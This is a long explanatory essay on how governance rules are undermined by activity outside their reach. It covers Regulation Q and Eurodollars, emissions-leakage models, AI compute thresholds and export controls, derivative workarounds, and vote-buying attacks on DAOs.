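# Governance Mechanisms Undermined by Activity Outside Their Jurisdiction

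## What it means for a rule to be undermined from outside

A law, regulation or voting procedure binds only certain people, places and transactions. If the activity it governs, or a close substitute, can take place outside those limits, the rule may lose some or all of its effect even if everyone it binds obeys it. Economists have studied this problem mostly in banking and tax, but it also arises in gambling law, shareholder voting, online organisations that govern themselves by tokens and, more recently, government controls on artificial intelligence.

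A well-known example is Regulation Q, the former US limit on the interest banks could pay their depositors. Congress ordered the limit in the Banking Act of 1933, on the theory that banks in the 1920s had bid too hard for deposits and then made bad investments to cover the cost. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), the act banned interest on demand deposits, which a customer can withdraw at any time, and directed the Federal Reserve to set maximum rates on savings and time deposits. The limits applied to banks in the United States but not to dollar deposits at a bank in London.

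Midland Bank, a British bank, began bidding for dollar deposits in mid-1955, according to Schenk's *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (1998). *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market* (Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong, 2022) reports that Midland paid 1.875 per cent on 30-day dollar deposits, more than a US bank could legally offer. It sold the dollars for sterling and contracted to buy them back at a premium of 2.125 per cent, so its sterling cost 4 per cent when the Bank of England's official rate was 4.5. Neither Midland nor its depositors had to break a US rule. Between 1964 and 1969, the market in dollar deposits outside the United States, the Eurodollar market, grew from $75 billion to $264 billion in 2020 dollars.

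Accounts differ on what started London's dollar market. Many begin with Britain's exchange controls of 1957, which restricted sterling lending to foreigners and led London banks to lend dollars instead. Schenk dates the start to 1955 and points to high interest rates and changes in the forward exchange market. The Boston Fed (2001) traces the market to Soviet banks, which feared that the US government would seize any dollars they kept in America. Regulation Q's interest cap explains the market's later growth better than its origin, because it barely constrained most deposits in the mid-1950s. In 1955 Treasury bills paid 1¾ per cent, while a US bank could pay 2½ per cent on savings. The ceiling was low enough to matter only on short-term money, the kind Midland wanted. By 1966 Treasury bills paid nearly 5 per cent, and the limits constrained deposits of every kind.

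Depositors could also get around the interest rate ceiling without moving their money to London. US savings banks invented accounts that worked like interest-bearing cheque accounts, and in the 1970s money market mutual funds, which were not banks and had no ceiling, drew in savers by paying market rates. Regulators kept looser limits on large deposits, reasoning that large depositors could take their money elsewhere. The ceiling therefore hurt people with small savings and few alternatives the most. According to Federal Reserve History, complaints that this was unfair finally broke the deadlock over repeal, while the Boston Fed gives more credit to the offshore market. Congress removed the controls in stages between 1980 and 2011.

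### Coverage, outside venues, avoidance and evasion

Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that a rule reaches, both legally and in practice, and it can differ widely between rules in the same sector. *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets* (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022) estimates it for American finance. Institutions subject to prudential regulation, meaning supervision of their financial soundness, held about 65 per cent of the sector's assets in the early 1980s and about 75 per cent by 2020. The two main tools that US regulators can tighten during a credit boom, bank stress tests and an adjustable capital requirement, reached only about a third of those regulated assets, or roughly a quarter of the total.

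An outside venue is a place, market or contract that a rule doesn't cover, where the activity or a substitute for it can continue. The venue can have strict rules of its own. Schenk attributes London's hold on the Eurodollar business to a British regime that kept money tight at home and left international finance relatively free, so Britain regulated strictly at home while attracting business that sought to avoid another country's rules.

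Avoidance means getting round a rule lawfully, and evasion means breaking it and hiding the breach. The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) draws a similar distinction for tax. In its glossary, evasion is always illegal and includes hiding taxable activity completely, while avoidance follows the letter of the law but defeats its spirit. The American who moved dollars to London was avoiding Regulation Q, whereas a bank in Ohio that secretly paid a favoured customer extra interest would have been evading it. The distinction is sometimes clear only afterwards. According to the glossary, most tax avoidance schemes do not work, and their users can end up paying more than the tax they tried to escape.

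The economist Charles Goodhart called the general mechanism the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that a rule which "actually bites" penalises those inside it relative to those just outside, so business moves towards the unregulated. A rule that burdens nobody drives no business away, which fits the quiet early decades of Regulation Q. The boundary can lie between countries or between kinds of firm, and Goodhart and Lastra's *Border problems* (2010) treats both as porous. Depositors crossed the first by opening accounts in London and the second by buying shares in money market funds.

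### Four routes around a rule

Outside activity can defeat a rule when the activity the rule covers moves to another country or another kind of firm. It can also do so in three other ways, and the differences among the four affect how a rulemaker can respond.

- The activity moves, as when a depositor shifts dollars from New York to London.
- The activity stays where it is and people reach it remotely, as when a company that cannot import a certain chip rents the use of one in a third country.
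- A derivative reproduces the forbidden position, as when a resident of a state that bans sports betting buys a financial contract that pays out if a team wins.
- An outsider pays those who decide, as when a stranger pays members of an online organisation to vote for a proposal that benefits the stranger.

Remote access has become a central problem in AI governance because controlling computing power, or compute, is one of the main ways governments regulate AI. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares the total number of operations to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed.

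The article gives several reasons why compute suits a regulator. Nobody can train a model without it, a developer can estimate the amount before training, and an inspector can verify it afterwards. Training a leading model also costs millions of dollars, so a rule that applies only above a certain amount of compute doesn't affect universities and small companies. Unlike model weights and algorithms, which anyone can copy, chips are physical goods that have to pass through ports, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, both attached duties to models trained above a compute threshold.

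Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, and its drawbacks affect which models a rule covers. The article cites estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train an equally capable model about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using about a sixteenth as much, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would miss the new model. There is also no agreed way to count training compute. Most estimates include only the final large training run, while the EU's act also counts work such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

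Regulators can learn little about who is using a chip from its location. In November, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule meant to stop companies from avoiding its chip export controls by using data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre's operations can now require a licence if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. This shifts the test from the hardware's location to the companies using it.

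Investors can use derivatives to get round a rule without moving anything. A derivative is a contract whose value follows that of something else, such as a barrel of oil, a share or an interest rate. Neither the buyer nor the seller needs to own the underlying asset (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2025). An airline worried about fuel costs can buy a contract that gains value when fuel prices rise, offsetting its higher bills. Similarly, an investor who is barred from owning a share can take on its gains and losses through a contract with a bank. A ban on ownership does not apply to that contract unless the ban is written to cover it.

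Banning one type of derivative may not be enough, because futures, options and swaps can often produce much the same result. Before 2010, US law required futures to trade on regulated exchanges, while swaps traded privately and largely without regulation. Between 2000 and the end of 2008, exchange trading grew by 475 per cent and the private market by 522 per cent. These rates are too similar to show that traders left the exchanges for the private market.

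Sports betting is the subject of a current dispute over this route. Kalshi, an American company, runs an app on which people trade contracts on future events, including football games. The company argues that these contracts are swaps under federal law and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*). One federal appeals court rejected this argument and sided with Nevada (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). By November 2026 the appeals courts had split two to one, Utah had charged the company and its founders with felonies, and the federal derivatives regulator had sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, it is uncertain whether Kalshi has found a lawful way around the states' rules or has been breaking them.

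### When someone buys the decision

Paying the people who decide is a different kind of problem, and it is clearest in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where members vote and software carries out the result. A DAO's rules are programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Members hold governance tokens, which they can trade like shares, and one token usually carries one vote.

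Suppose a member proposes that the DAO lend part of its treasury to a borrower. Token holders vote over several days. If they vote enough tokens and the majority is in favour, the program sends the money, often after a short delay. In the purest version, no director or bank officer has to approve the transfer.

Now suppose that the borrower has paid the holders of the deciding tokens to vote yes. Every step followed the DAO's rules, because eligible holders cast the votes, the software counted them correctly and the treasury paid out as the vote directed. With the other routes, the rule fails because people move some activity out of its reach. Here the rule applies to everyone and works exactly as written, but it does not cover the payment with which the outsider bought the result.

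When activity moves outside a rule's reach, an observer can in principle compare how much it fell inside with how much it rose outside. Vote buying leaves no fall to measure, and turnout may even go up. Extending the voting rules to more people would not help, because the bribed voters already follow them. The rulemaker has to reach the payment itself or change how votes turn into decisions. Public elections do both, since the law punishes vote buying and the secret ballot stops buyers from checking how people voted. Many DAO votes are public, so buyers can check whether bribed voters voted as agreed.

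### What the evidence can miss

Theory can establish that there is a way around a rule and which direction people will move, but not, by itself, how many will move. Goodhart's argument implies a flow towards the unregulated sector, but its size depends on how easily customers can switch, which a modeller has to assume or measure. The same limit applies to broader claims about AI. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that risk-based AI rules push harm into unregulated domains and towards less visible actors. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper offers no data, and its argument is equally consistent with a rule losing a twentieth of its benefit or nearly all of it.

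Before-and-after studies provide numbers, but their main weakness is that other things change at the same time. Crediting all the growth in Eurodollars to Regulation Q, for example, would wrongly include the effects of Suez-era exchange controls and Soviet caution. The data may also omit the outside venue. Arseneau and colleagues left out hedge funds and private equity firms because the official accounts do not report them separately. Their measure shows the regulated share of US finance rising, while CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance* maintains that the reforms after 2008 moved much of the risk to places that bank supervisors see less well. Both can be right, since some of the risk could have moved to the missing firms.

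Blockchain voting records are unusually complete, down to the individual token, but they do not show why anyone voted as they did, so a vote bought with a private payment looks like any other. Legal analysis can establish exactly what a text covers, but not whether anyone enforces it. When the text is contested, the analysis may also be wrong about what it covers, as the Kalshi litigation shows.

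Enforcement files are the richest source on evasion, with names, dates, prices and sometimes messages between evaders, but they cover only people who were caught. Suppose that customs officers seize 20 illegal shipments in a year. Smugglers sent 40 shipments if officers caught half of them and 1,000 if officers caught one in fifty, but the 20 case files would look the same either way. If seizures double the next year, smuggling may have grown, or the agency may have hired more inspectors. Avoidance is easier to count because people have less reason to hide it. Estimates of the Eurodollar market, for example, exist because banks in eight European countries reported their dollar liabilities, though the figures leave out banks elsewhere.

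Case histories, by contrast, overstate how often rules fail. Historians, journalists and economists write about rules that collapse in interesting ways, as Regulation Q famously did, and seldom about rules that hold. Suppose that 40 of 100 rules fail because the activity goes elsewhere, and that scholars write about 30 of the failures and five of the successes. The failure rate in that literature would be 86 per cent, when the true rate is 40 per cent.

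Enforcement files understate how much evasion a particular rule suffers, and case histories overstate how many rules fail, so averaging them would produce a number with no clear meaning. A researcher can reduce the error in case histories by starting with every rule of a given type adopted in a given period, whether or not it failed. Reducing the error in enforcement files takes a measure that does not depend on anyone getting caught, such as a comparison of the goods a factory shipped with the goods that lawful buyers can account for.

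## Models of activity that moves out of a rule's reach

Suppose a rule reduces the activity it covers by A and causes outside activity to rise by B. The leakage rate is B/A, and the net reduction is A − B. If a carbon tax cuts emissions from a country's factories by 100 tonnes, and foreign factories emit 30 tonnes more because they pick up the lost orders, leakage is 30 per cent and the world's emissions fall by 70 tonnes. A government that counted only its own factories would report a reduction of 100 tonnes.

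Leakage can exceed 100 per cent if the outside activity does more harm than the activity it replaces. Suppose the tax cuts domestic steel output by 100 tonnes and foreign mills increase theirs by 60. Leakage is 60 per cent when measured in steel. But if domestic mills emit one tonne of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and foreign mills emit two, domestic emissions fall by 100 tonnes while foreign emissions rise by 120. Leakage is then 120 per cent when measured in emissions, and the tax has raised total emissions. An AI safety rule could fail in the same way if it stopped 100 risky experiments at careful laboratories and 60 of them went ahead at laboratories where each was twice as dangerous.

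Estimates of leakage vary widely. For steel under the EU's emissions trading scheme, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives an illustrative range of 25 to 30 per cent, or much higher, unless the industry's environmental efficiency improves. Economists have also measured leakage among banks.

### When moving pays

A firm gains by leaving a rule's reach when

C > M + pF

where C is the cost of complying, M is the cost of moving, p is the chance of a penalty and F is its size. M includes everything the firm gives up by going, such as staff who will not relocate and customers it can no longer serve. For lawful avoidance pF is zero, unless the law also applies to conduct abroad.

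In a simple model, 100 firms each do one unit of harm a year. A rule costs each firm $10 million a year to follow, and a firm that follows it does half as much harm. The firms' moving costs are spread evenly from zero to $50 million a year, and leaving carries no penalty. The 20 firms that can move for less than $10 million leave and do as much harm as before, while the other 80 comply. The table shows how the result changes when one or two of these assumptions change.

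| Case | Firms that leave | Fall inside (A) | Rise outside (B) | Leakage rate | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 20 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 40 |
| Compliance costs twice as much | 40 | 70 | 40 | 57% | 30 |
| Moving costs half as much | 40 | 70 | 40 | 57% | 30 |
| Leavers face a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine | 10 | 55 | 10 | 18% | 45 |
| Compliance costs twice as much and removes 80% of the harm | 40 | 88 | 40 | 45% | 48 |

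Higher compliance costs and lower relocation costs both raise leakage, and here they also reduce the net benefit. In the last row, the rule causes more leakage than the original rule but prevents more harm, because the firms that stay do so much less harm. A high leakage rate is therefore not enough to show that a weaker rule would be better.

Activity can leak even if firms don't move, because their customers can switch to an uncovered supplier. Switching is easier when the uncovered product is a close substitute, as money market funds were for bank deposits under Regulation Q. It also depends on geography. Fowlie et al. (2012) study the American cement market, where the import share had exceeded 20 per cent in recent years. Some regional markets are open to foreign cement, while landlocked ones are sheltered from it, so a national carbon price would probably cause more leakage on the coast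 than inland.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) uses game theory to study users, developers and regulators. It acknowledges that its model omits companies that relocate to escape burdensome rules. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much activity a national AI law would drive abroad.

### Fowlie's model of partial regulation

The standard treatment of leakage to uncovered rivals is Meredith Fowlie's *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (2009), which models an industry where a regulator can reach only some of the polluters. Her 2007 working paper sets out the model in detail.

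A few firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to make, knowing that the price falls as total output rises. The firms differ in production costs and pollution per unit, and can't change either in the short run. Firms covered by the rule pay a fixed price for each tonne they emit, which works like a tax. Pollution does the same damage wherever it comes from.

The tax raises the covered firms' costs, so they produce less. The product's price rises, and the exempt firms respond by producing more. When all the covered firms pollute at the same rate, Fowlie's equations reduce to

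leakage rate = (e₀ / e₁) × N₀ / (N₀ + 1)

where e₀ is the exempt firms' average emissions per unit of output, e₁ is the covered firms' rate and N₀ is the number of exempt firms. If everyone is equally dirty, one exempt rival produces 50 per cent leakage and nine produce 90 per cent. The tax does not appear in the formula. A higher tax increases the amount that leaks, but it increases the fall inside in the same proportion. Strictness affects the leakage rate when firms decide whether to move, but not when existing rivals just expand.

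Which companies a rule covers can matter more than how many it covers. Suppose one power company emits one tonne per unit of electricity and another emits three. The tax is $3 a tonne, and each extra unit sold lowers the price of electricity by $1.

- If the tax covers only the clean company, its output falls by 2 units and the dirty company's rises by 1. Emissions go up by 1 tonne, and leakage is 150 per cent.
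- If the tax covers only the dirty company, its output falls by 6 units and the clean company's rises by 3. Emissions fall by 15 tonnes, and leakage is 17 per cent.
- If the tax covers both, the dirty company's output falls by 5 units and the clean company's rises by 1. Emissions fall by 14 tonnes.

Partial regulation beats full regulation here because taxing the clean firm too would make it harder for that firm to displace the dirty one. With two firms, partial regulation is better whenever the regulated firm pollutes more than twice as much per unit as the exempt one.

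Partial regulation can also lead to lower production costs than full regulation. Firms with market power hold back output to keep prices up, so some production takes place at higher-cost firms. If the exempt firms have lower costs, a partial rule shifts production towards them and the industry makes its product more cheaply. Full regulation also reduces output that was already too low. A regulator who cares about consumers and production costs as well as pollution may therefore prefer the partial rule, even if it cuts emissions less.

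Fowlie then applied the model to California's electricity market, where the state could regulate its own power plants but not those in neighbouring states that sold into the market. The 2009 article found that exempting the outside plants would achieve about a third of the emissions cuts of full regulation, at more than twice the cost per ton. In the working paper's simulations, partial regulation cut total emissions by about 3 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent under full regulation, and leakage was between 62 and 65 per cent. The results varied by the hour. When demand was low, the next plant to switch on in the Southwest was likely to burn coal, and leakage could cancel out the entire emissions cut. When demand was high, the extra power from outside was often cleaner than California's own, and partial regulation could reduce emissions more than full regulation.

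These are simulations of a policy, based on 2004 demand, and they leave out the construction of new plants. The versions with strategic firms reproduced that year's average prices to within 2 per cent but overstated total emissions by 5 to 6 per cent. The percentages are less certain than the general lesson that a regulator needs to know how much exempt producers emit for each additional unit of output, because displaced production moves to them.

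Leakage generally rises with competition, because customers of a covered firm have more rivals to turn to. In a perfectly competitive market with constant costs, if the cheapest producer is covered, a tax moves no business unless it makes an exempt producer cheaper, in which case all of it moves.

A rule can also cover one stage of production and miss another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Weak safety requirements on the specialist alone can leave the finished product less safe than it would be with no requirements. Paz describes companies responding in a similar way, by passing risk on to downstream users.

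### Harms that depend on the total, the weakest or the largest

Fowlie's model adds up emissions, which is right for carbon dioxide because the climate responds to the total. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that individual contributions to a public good can combine in other ways, and Sandler (2006) applied the idea to military alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons. The outcome can depend on the smallest contribution, as when a flood gets through the lowest section of a wall, or on the largest, as when one country's rocket deflects an asteroid and protects everyone.

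Just as one actor's success can protect everybody from the asteroid, one actor's harmful activity can endanger everybody. The economist Scott Barrett calls such cases problems of "mutual restraint", a category that the research group AI Impacts (2016) borrowed from him. His example is nuclear non-proliferation, where everyone's safety depends on countries not acquiring nuclear weapons.

The effect of a given leakage rate can differ greatly between these kinds of harm. Suppose 20 developers each plan a very large AI training run of the same size, and a country bans all the runs. Nineteen developers cancel and one moves its run abroad, so the leakage rate is 5 per cent.

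If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the ban lowers the chance of at least one disaster from about 18 per cent to 1 per cent. The total risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each run, so the leak is minor. But if a system of that size would behave in the same harmful way whoever trained it, the danger is that anyone builds one at all. The largest run in the world is still as big as before, so the ban has achieved nothing except perhaps a delay.

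Weakest-link harms are just as sensitive to small gaps. If 20 companies hold copies of the same dangerous model, a thief only has to steal it from the one with the worst security. If the thief can find that company, tightening security at the other 19 does little good.

AI risks include all three kinds. Discrimination by hiring software adds up across employers, so a law that covers 95 per cent of them achieves most of the possible benefit. Theft of model weights is closer to a weakest-link problem. The risk of losing control over the most capable system depends on the largest or least restrained developer, at least if one such system could do irreversible damage. A rule against that kind of harm needs to cover nearly all of the few large projects but can ignore thousands of small ones, which is one attraction of compute thresholds.

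Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply Hirshleifer's categories to AI safety measures. They treat shared safety standards as an aggregate effort, which needs broad participation partly to prevent "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with lighter rules. They put basic monitoring in the weakest-link category, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Technical safety breakthroughs go in the best-shot category. Such a breakthrough could help developers whom no law reaches, if they choose to use it.

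The choice of category reflects a dispute about how AI harms will arise. People who expect these harms to come mostly from many ordinary failures can accept moderate leakage, while those who expect one system to be decisive cannot, and they have more reason to want an international agreement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a position compatible with both views, which is that coordination doesn't require identical rules everywhere, but its effectiveness depends on covering the actors and activities relevant to the particular hazard.

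### Governments and companies choosing strategically

The models so far hold the rule fixed while firms react to it, but in practice governments also react, to firms and to each other. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) analyses this as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies decide whether to comply or evade, which here includes lawful avoidance. If they evade, the government can tolerate it or step up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can then leave the market, as Google did in China rather than comply with censorship.

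When many countries play this game at once, Lancieri and colleagues see four possible outcomes:

- Countries keep different rules and put up with some avoidance, which works if compliance is cheap.
- Governments harmonise their rules, often with support from companies that want to avoid the cost of following many regimes.
- One large jurisdiction sets the standard for everyone because companies find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule worldwide.
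- Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost, and companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

Governments that tolerate differences in rules let companies shop for the lightest one, while those that close every gap split the market and raise costs. Lancieri and colleagues expect a version of the fourth outcome, with selective cooperation between allies. Their framework shows which choices lead to which outcome, but it contains no estimates of how likely companies are to move.

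The third outcome is known as the Brussels effect, after the EU's record of exporting its rules. Here B is negative. If a rule cuts harm by 100 units at home and companies also cut 30 units abroad, the leakage rate is minus 30 per cent and the net reduction is 130. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies change their products worldwide, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws. It also treats the spread of rules as a matter of degree.

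The de facto effect requires a market that companies don't want to lose and a product that is expensive to make in two versions. Apple switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them. Many multinationals also adopted the standards of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, across their operations, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*. A company can't escape a rule that applies to whatever it sells in Europe by moving an office abroad. It would also have to give up its European customers, which makes M much larger.

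AI is a harder case because companies can withhold a product from one region or release it there later. Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. A developer could also train a dangerous model and never sell it in the EU, in which case control over market access would give EU regulators little leverage.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU has since delayed duties for many high-risk AI systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products has until August 2028, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that pressure from large technology companies, the US government and some member states contributed to the delay, along with a lack of readiness. If that is right, the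 prospect of losing business weakened the rule before the business had moved. A measure of leakage would miss this weakening because it treats the rule as fixed.

### Does regulation drive AI developers abroad?

Companies often predict explicitly that rules will push activity elsewhere. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 that "regulatory arbitrage" would send AI development to places with little oversight. In a submission to the UK, it argued that investment and talent would go where the rules encouraged AI training. Tech Nation, a British network for technology companies, reported a survey in which 43 per cent of UK founders were considering moving their headquarters abroad.

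*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the premise that safety rules impose a heavy cost. In the terms used above, Abiri argues that C is small and sometimes negative. He cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration and inflexible labour markets. Clear rules can also attract money. In a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision, participants' funding rose by 15 per cent.

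Abiri also denies that China offers an escape from regulation. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while officials assessed it. The delay is evidence that a rival country regulates, but also that regulation can slow a product down. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking reform after the 2008 crisis, which raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

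Neither side has measured relocation. The founders were describing plans they might not carry out, and a company can move its headquarters without moving its researchers or its chips. OpenAI also has an interest in lighter rules. Much of Abiri's evidence concerns whether regulation slows innovation rather than whether developers leave, and it comes largely from finance, cars and medicines. In one survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation, investors answered questions about digital assets.

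Abiri's other main argument is that a country gains little by dropping its safeguards, because technological leads don't last. On one public ranking, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. Such rapid catch-up weakens the case for sacrificing safety to stay ahead. But it also means that developers outside a national safety rule's reach can soon build what the rule restrains at home, which is a reason not to rely on that rule alone to prevent harms that a single developer could cause.

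## Models of outside payments that change a decision

An outsider can also defeat a rule without anyone relocating, by paying the people who apply it. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how large the payment must be. It can be a tiny fraction of the harm the decision causes, because a voter with little influence over the result loses little by selling their vote.

### The price of a single vote

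Suppose a DAO has 10,000 members, each holding 0.01 per cent of its tokens, and a proposal would destroy $20 million of the value they share, or $2,000 per member. An outsider who would gain from the proposal offers to pay for yes votes.

A member who thinks only about money compares the bribe with the expected loss from voting yes, which is $2,000 multiplied by the chance that their vote decides the result. If that chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $2, so any bribe above $2 is worth taking. The outsider needs 5,001 votes, and buying 5,100 to be safe costs about $10,200. The members who sold their votes would lose $10.2 million in total.

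Each seller bears very little of the damage the sale causes. A one-in-1,000 chance of destroying $20 million is an expected loss of $20,000 for the whole membership, of which the seller bears $2. All the members would be better off if nobody sold, but each still gains by selling.

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) applies this pricing rule to bitcoin miners, who in effect vote with computing power on which version of the ledger is correct. Someone who controls most of that power can rewrite recent transactions. The economist Eric Budish had put an upper limit on the cost of bribing miners by assuming that the briber must compensate them for everything they would lose if the currency collapsed. On one set of assumptions, that came to more than 1.2 million bitcoins, slightly over 5 per cent of those in existence. Newman points out that a miner only needs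 compensation for the extra risk that their own participation creates. If no bribed miner has more than a 1 per cent chance of changing the result, this compensation falls to about 12,000 bitcoins. The briber must also replace the income that miners forgo during the attack.

The price of a vote depends heavily on the chance that it will be decisive. If the other 9,999 DAO members all voted by coin toss, the chance that one member's vote would decide the outcome would be about one in 125. Each vote would then cost $16, and the whole purchase about $81,000. A member who was certain of casting the deciding vote would want the full $2,000.

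Certainty of being decisive is implausible in a large vote. Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2008), in *Vote Buying*, show that a few unpredictable voters are enough to rule it out. If 100 people vote at random, nobody else's chance of being decisive can exceed about 8 per cent, however the remaining members vote. A buyer can also reduce this chance by buying more votes than the proposal needs. According to Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, the cheapest reliable strategy is to offer small bribes publicly to a large majority, because each voter then expects the proposal to pass anyway.

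### Large holders, loyal voters and rival buyers

The example assumes that there is only one buyer and that every member is small, cares only about money, trusts the buyer to pay and faces no penalty for selling.

Large holders charge much more per token. Suppose the same DAO has 100 members with 1 per cent each. Each would lose $200,000, and if the chance of being decisive also rises a hundredfold, to one in ten, a vote costs $20,000. Buying 51 members' votes then costs $1.02 million, a hundred times as much for the same number of tokens. Newman similarly expects a miner's chance of tipping the result to rise roughly in line with the miner's size, so the price of a miner's support rises with the square of the miner's size.

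Loyalty and legal penalties raise the price too. If each member needs another $50 to betray the DAO, 5,100 votes cost about $265,000. If instead each faces a 1 per cent chance of a $10,000 fine, they cost about $520,000. Some members will not sell at any price, and the purchase fails if they hold most of the tokens and vote. But if only 1,000 loyal members vote, the buyer can win with 1,001 votes for about $2,000, unless the DAO requires a higher turnout.

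A rival buyer doesn't necessarily push up the price of votes. Dekel and colleagues model two parties that take turns raising their offers. When they pay for votes up front, the party that values winning more wins and pays almost nothing. The other party stays out because it would have to pay for any votes it bought even if it lost.

In one example with three voters, party X values winning at 2.2 and party Y at 4.2, and offers must be in whole units. Two of the voters prefer X. Y offers 1 per vote. X could match that, but Y could then afford to pay 2 each for the two votes it needs. X could not match that offer and would be left paying for a useless vote, so it offers nothing, and Y wins for a total of 2.

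If the parties can only promise to deliver benefits after winning, X wins the same contest. A party that loses pays nothing, so both parties are free to bid. Voters' preferences also count, because voters keep control of their votes. In this version, voters near the middle can receive substantial sums.

In the DAO's case, the up-front version favours a raider, who would gain $5 million, over a member with a 10 per cent stake, who would lose only $2 million. The members together would lose $20 million and could outbid the raider, but they would have to pool their money, and each would prefer the others to pay.

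The near-zero price depends on each party knowing fairly well how much the other values winning. The result holds under a little uncertainty, but Dekel and colleagues think equilibria with substantial payments probably exist as well. They also cite historical work on Britain and the United States, according to which payments to voters were small before secret ballots.

### Bribes that the buyer never pays

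*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can steer a committee at little or no cost by offering a larger reward for decisive votes. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for DAOs. In the running example, the outsider would offer each of the 10,000 members one cent for a yes vote, plus $2,000 if that vote is decisive. A member who accepts ends up a cent ahead either way, because the $2,000 covers the loss from casting a decisive vote. If everyone accepts, no vote is decisive and the outsider pays $100 in total.

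The outsider must still have, or appear to have, enough money to cover the promised payments. If exactly 5,001 members voted yes, every one of those votes would be decisive and the outsider would owe about $10 million. Members who doubted that the outsider could pay would have no reason to accept.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), which credits the idea to Andrew Miller, describes a related attack that works on voters who have no stake in the outcome. The target is SchellingCoin, a system where people vote on whether a statement is true and those who side with the majority earn a reward, P. Voters who expect others to be honest therefore do best by being honest too. The attacker promises to pay P plus a small bonus, epsilon, to anyone who votes for the falsehood, but only if the majority votes for the truth.

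With a reward of $10 and an extra $1, a voter faces these payoffs:

| | Vote for the truth | Vote for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote for the truth | $10 | $11 |
| Most others vote for the falsehood | $0 | $10 |

Voting for the falsehood pays more in both rows, so even a voter who is sure the attack will fail earns more by joining it. If all voters reason this way, the falsehood wins and the attacker owes nothing.

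Voters might try to exploit the offer by arranging for 51 per cent to vote for the truth and 49 per cent to collect the bribe, but the arrangement fails because those assigned to the truth can earn more by switching. Buterin thought it simpler to require a deposit from each voter and confiscate the deposits of those in the minority, an approach he attributes to Paul Sztorc. In the example above, with 1,001 voters, the attacker has to be able to pay up to $5,500. If each voter also stands to lose a $1,000 deposit, the attacker has to promise more than $1,010 per voter, and the maximum payout rises to about $500,000.

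The deposit doesn't rule out the attack, but it limits it to people who can credibly promise that much. In a follow-up post, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, Buterin (2015) described the weakness as one that requires an attacker willing to commit a large enough sum. Bitcoin mining is open to the same attack in theory because miners earn rewards only on the version of the ledger that wins. Buterin tentatively suggested that Bitcoin has survived because enough miners act from motives other than profit to make attackers unsure of success.

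### Dark DAOs

Most vote markets work badly because neither side can rely on the other. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 Hacking Distributed blog post by Daian, Kell, Miers and Juels, lists three obstacles: criminal law, the secret ballot, and the seller's lack of any guarantee of payment.

Blockchain voting weakens all three obstacles to vote buying. Users operate under pseudonyms and across borders, which makes prosecution harder. Votes are often public, so buyers can check them. A program can hold the buyer's money and release it when the seller has voted as agreed.

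Daian and his co-authors used the name Dark DAO for an organisation that buys votes in this way and keeps the purchases secret. Austgen and colleagues later built a working prototype and set out what such a scheme must provide:

- The seller receives the money if, and only if, the vote goes as agreed.
- The buyer controls only the agreed vote, and the seller can otherwise use the account as before.
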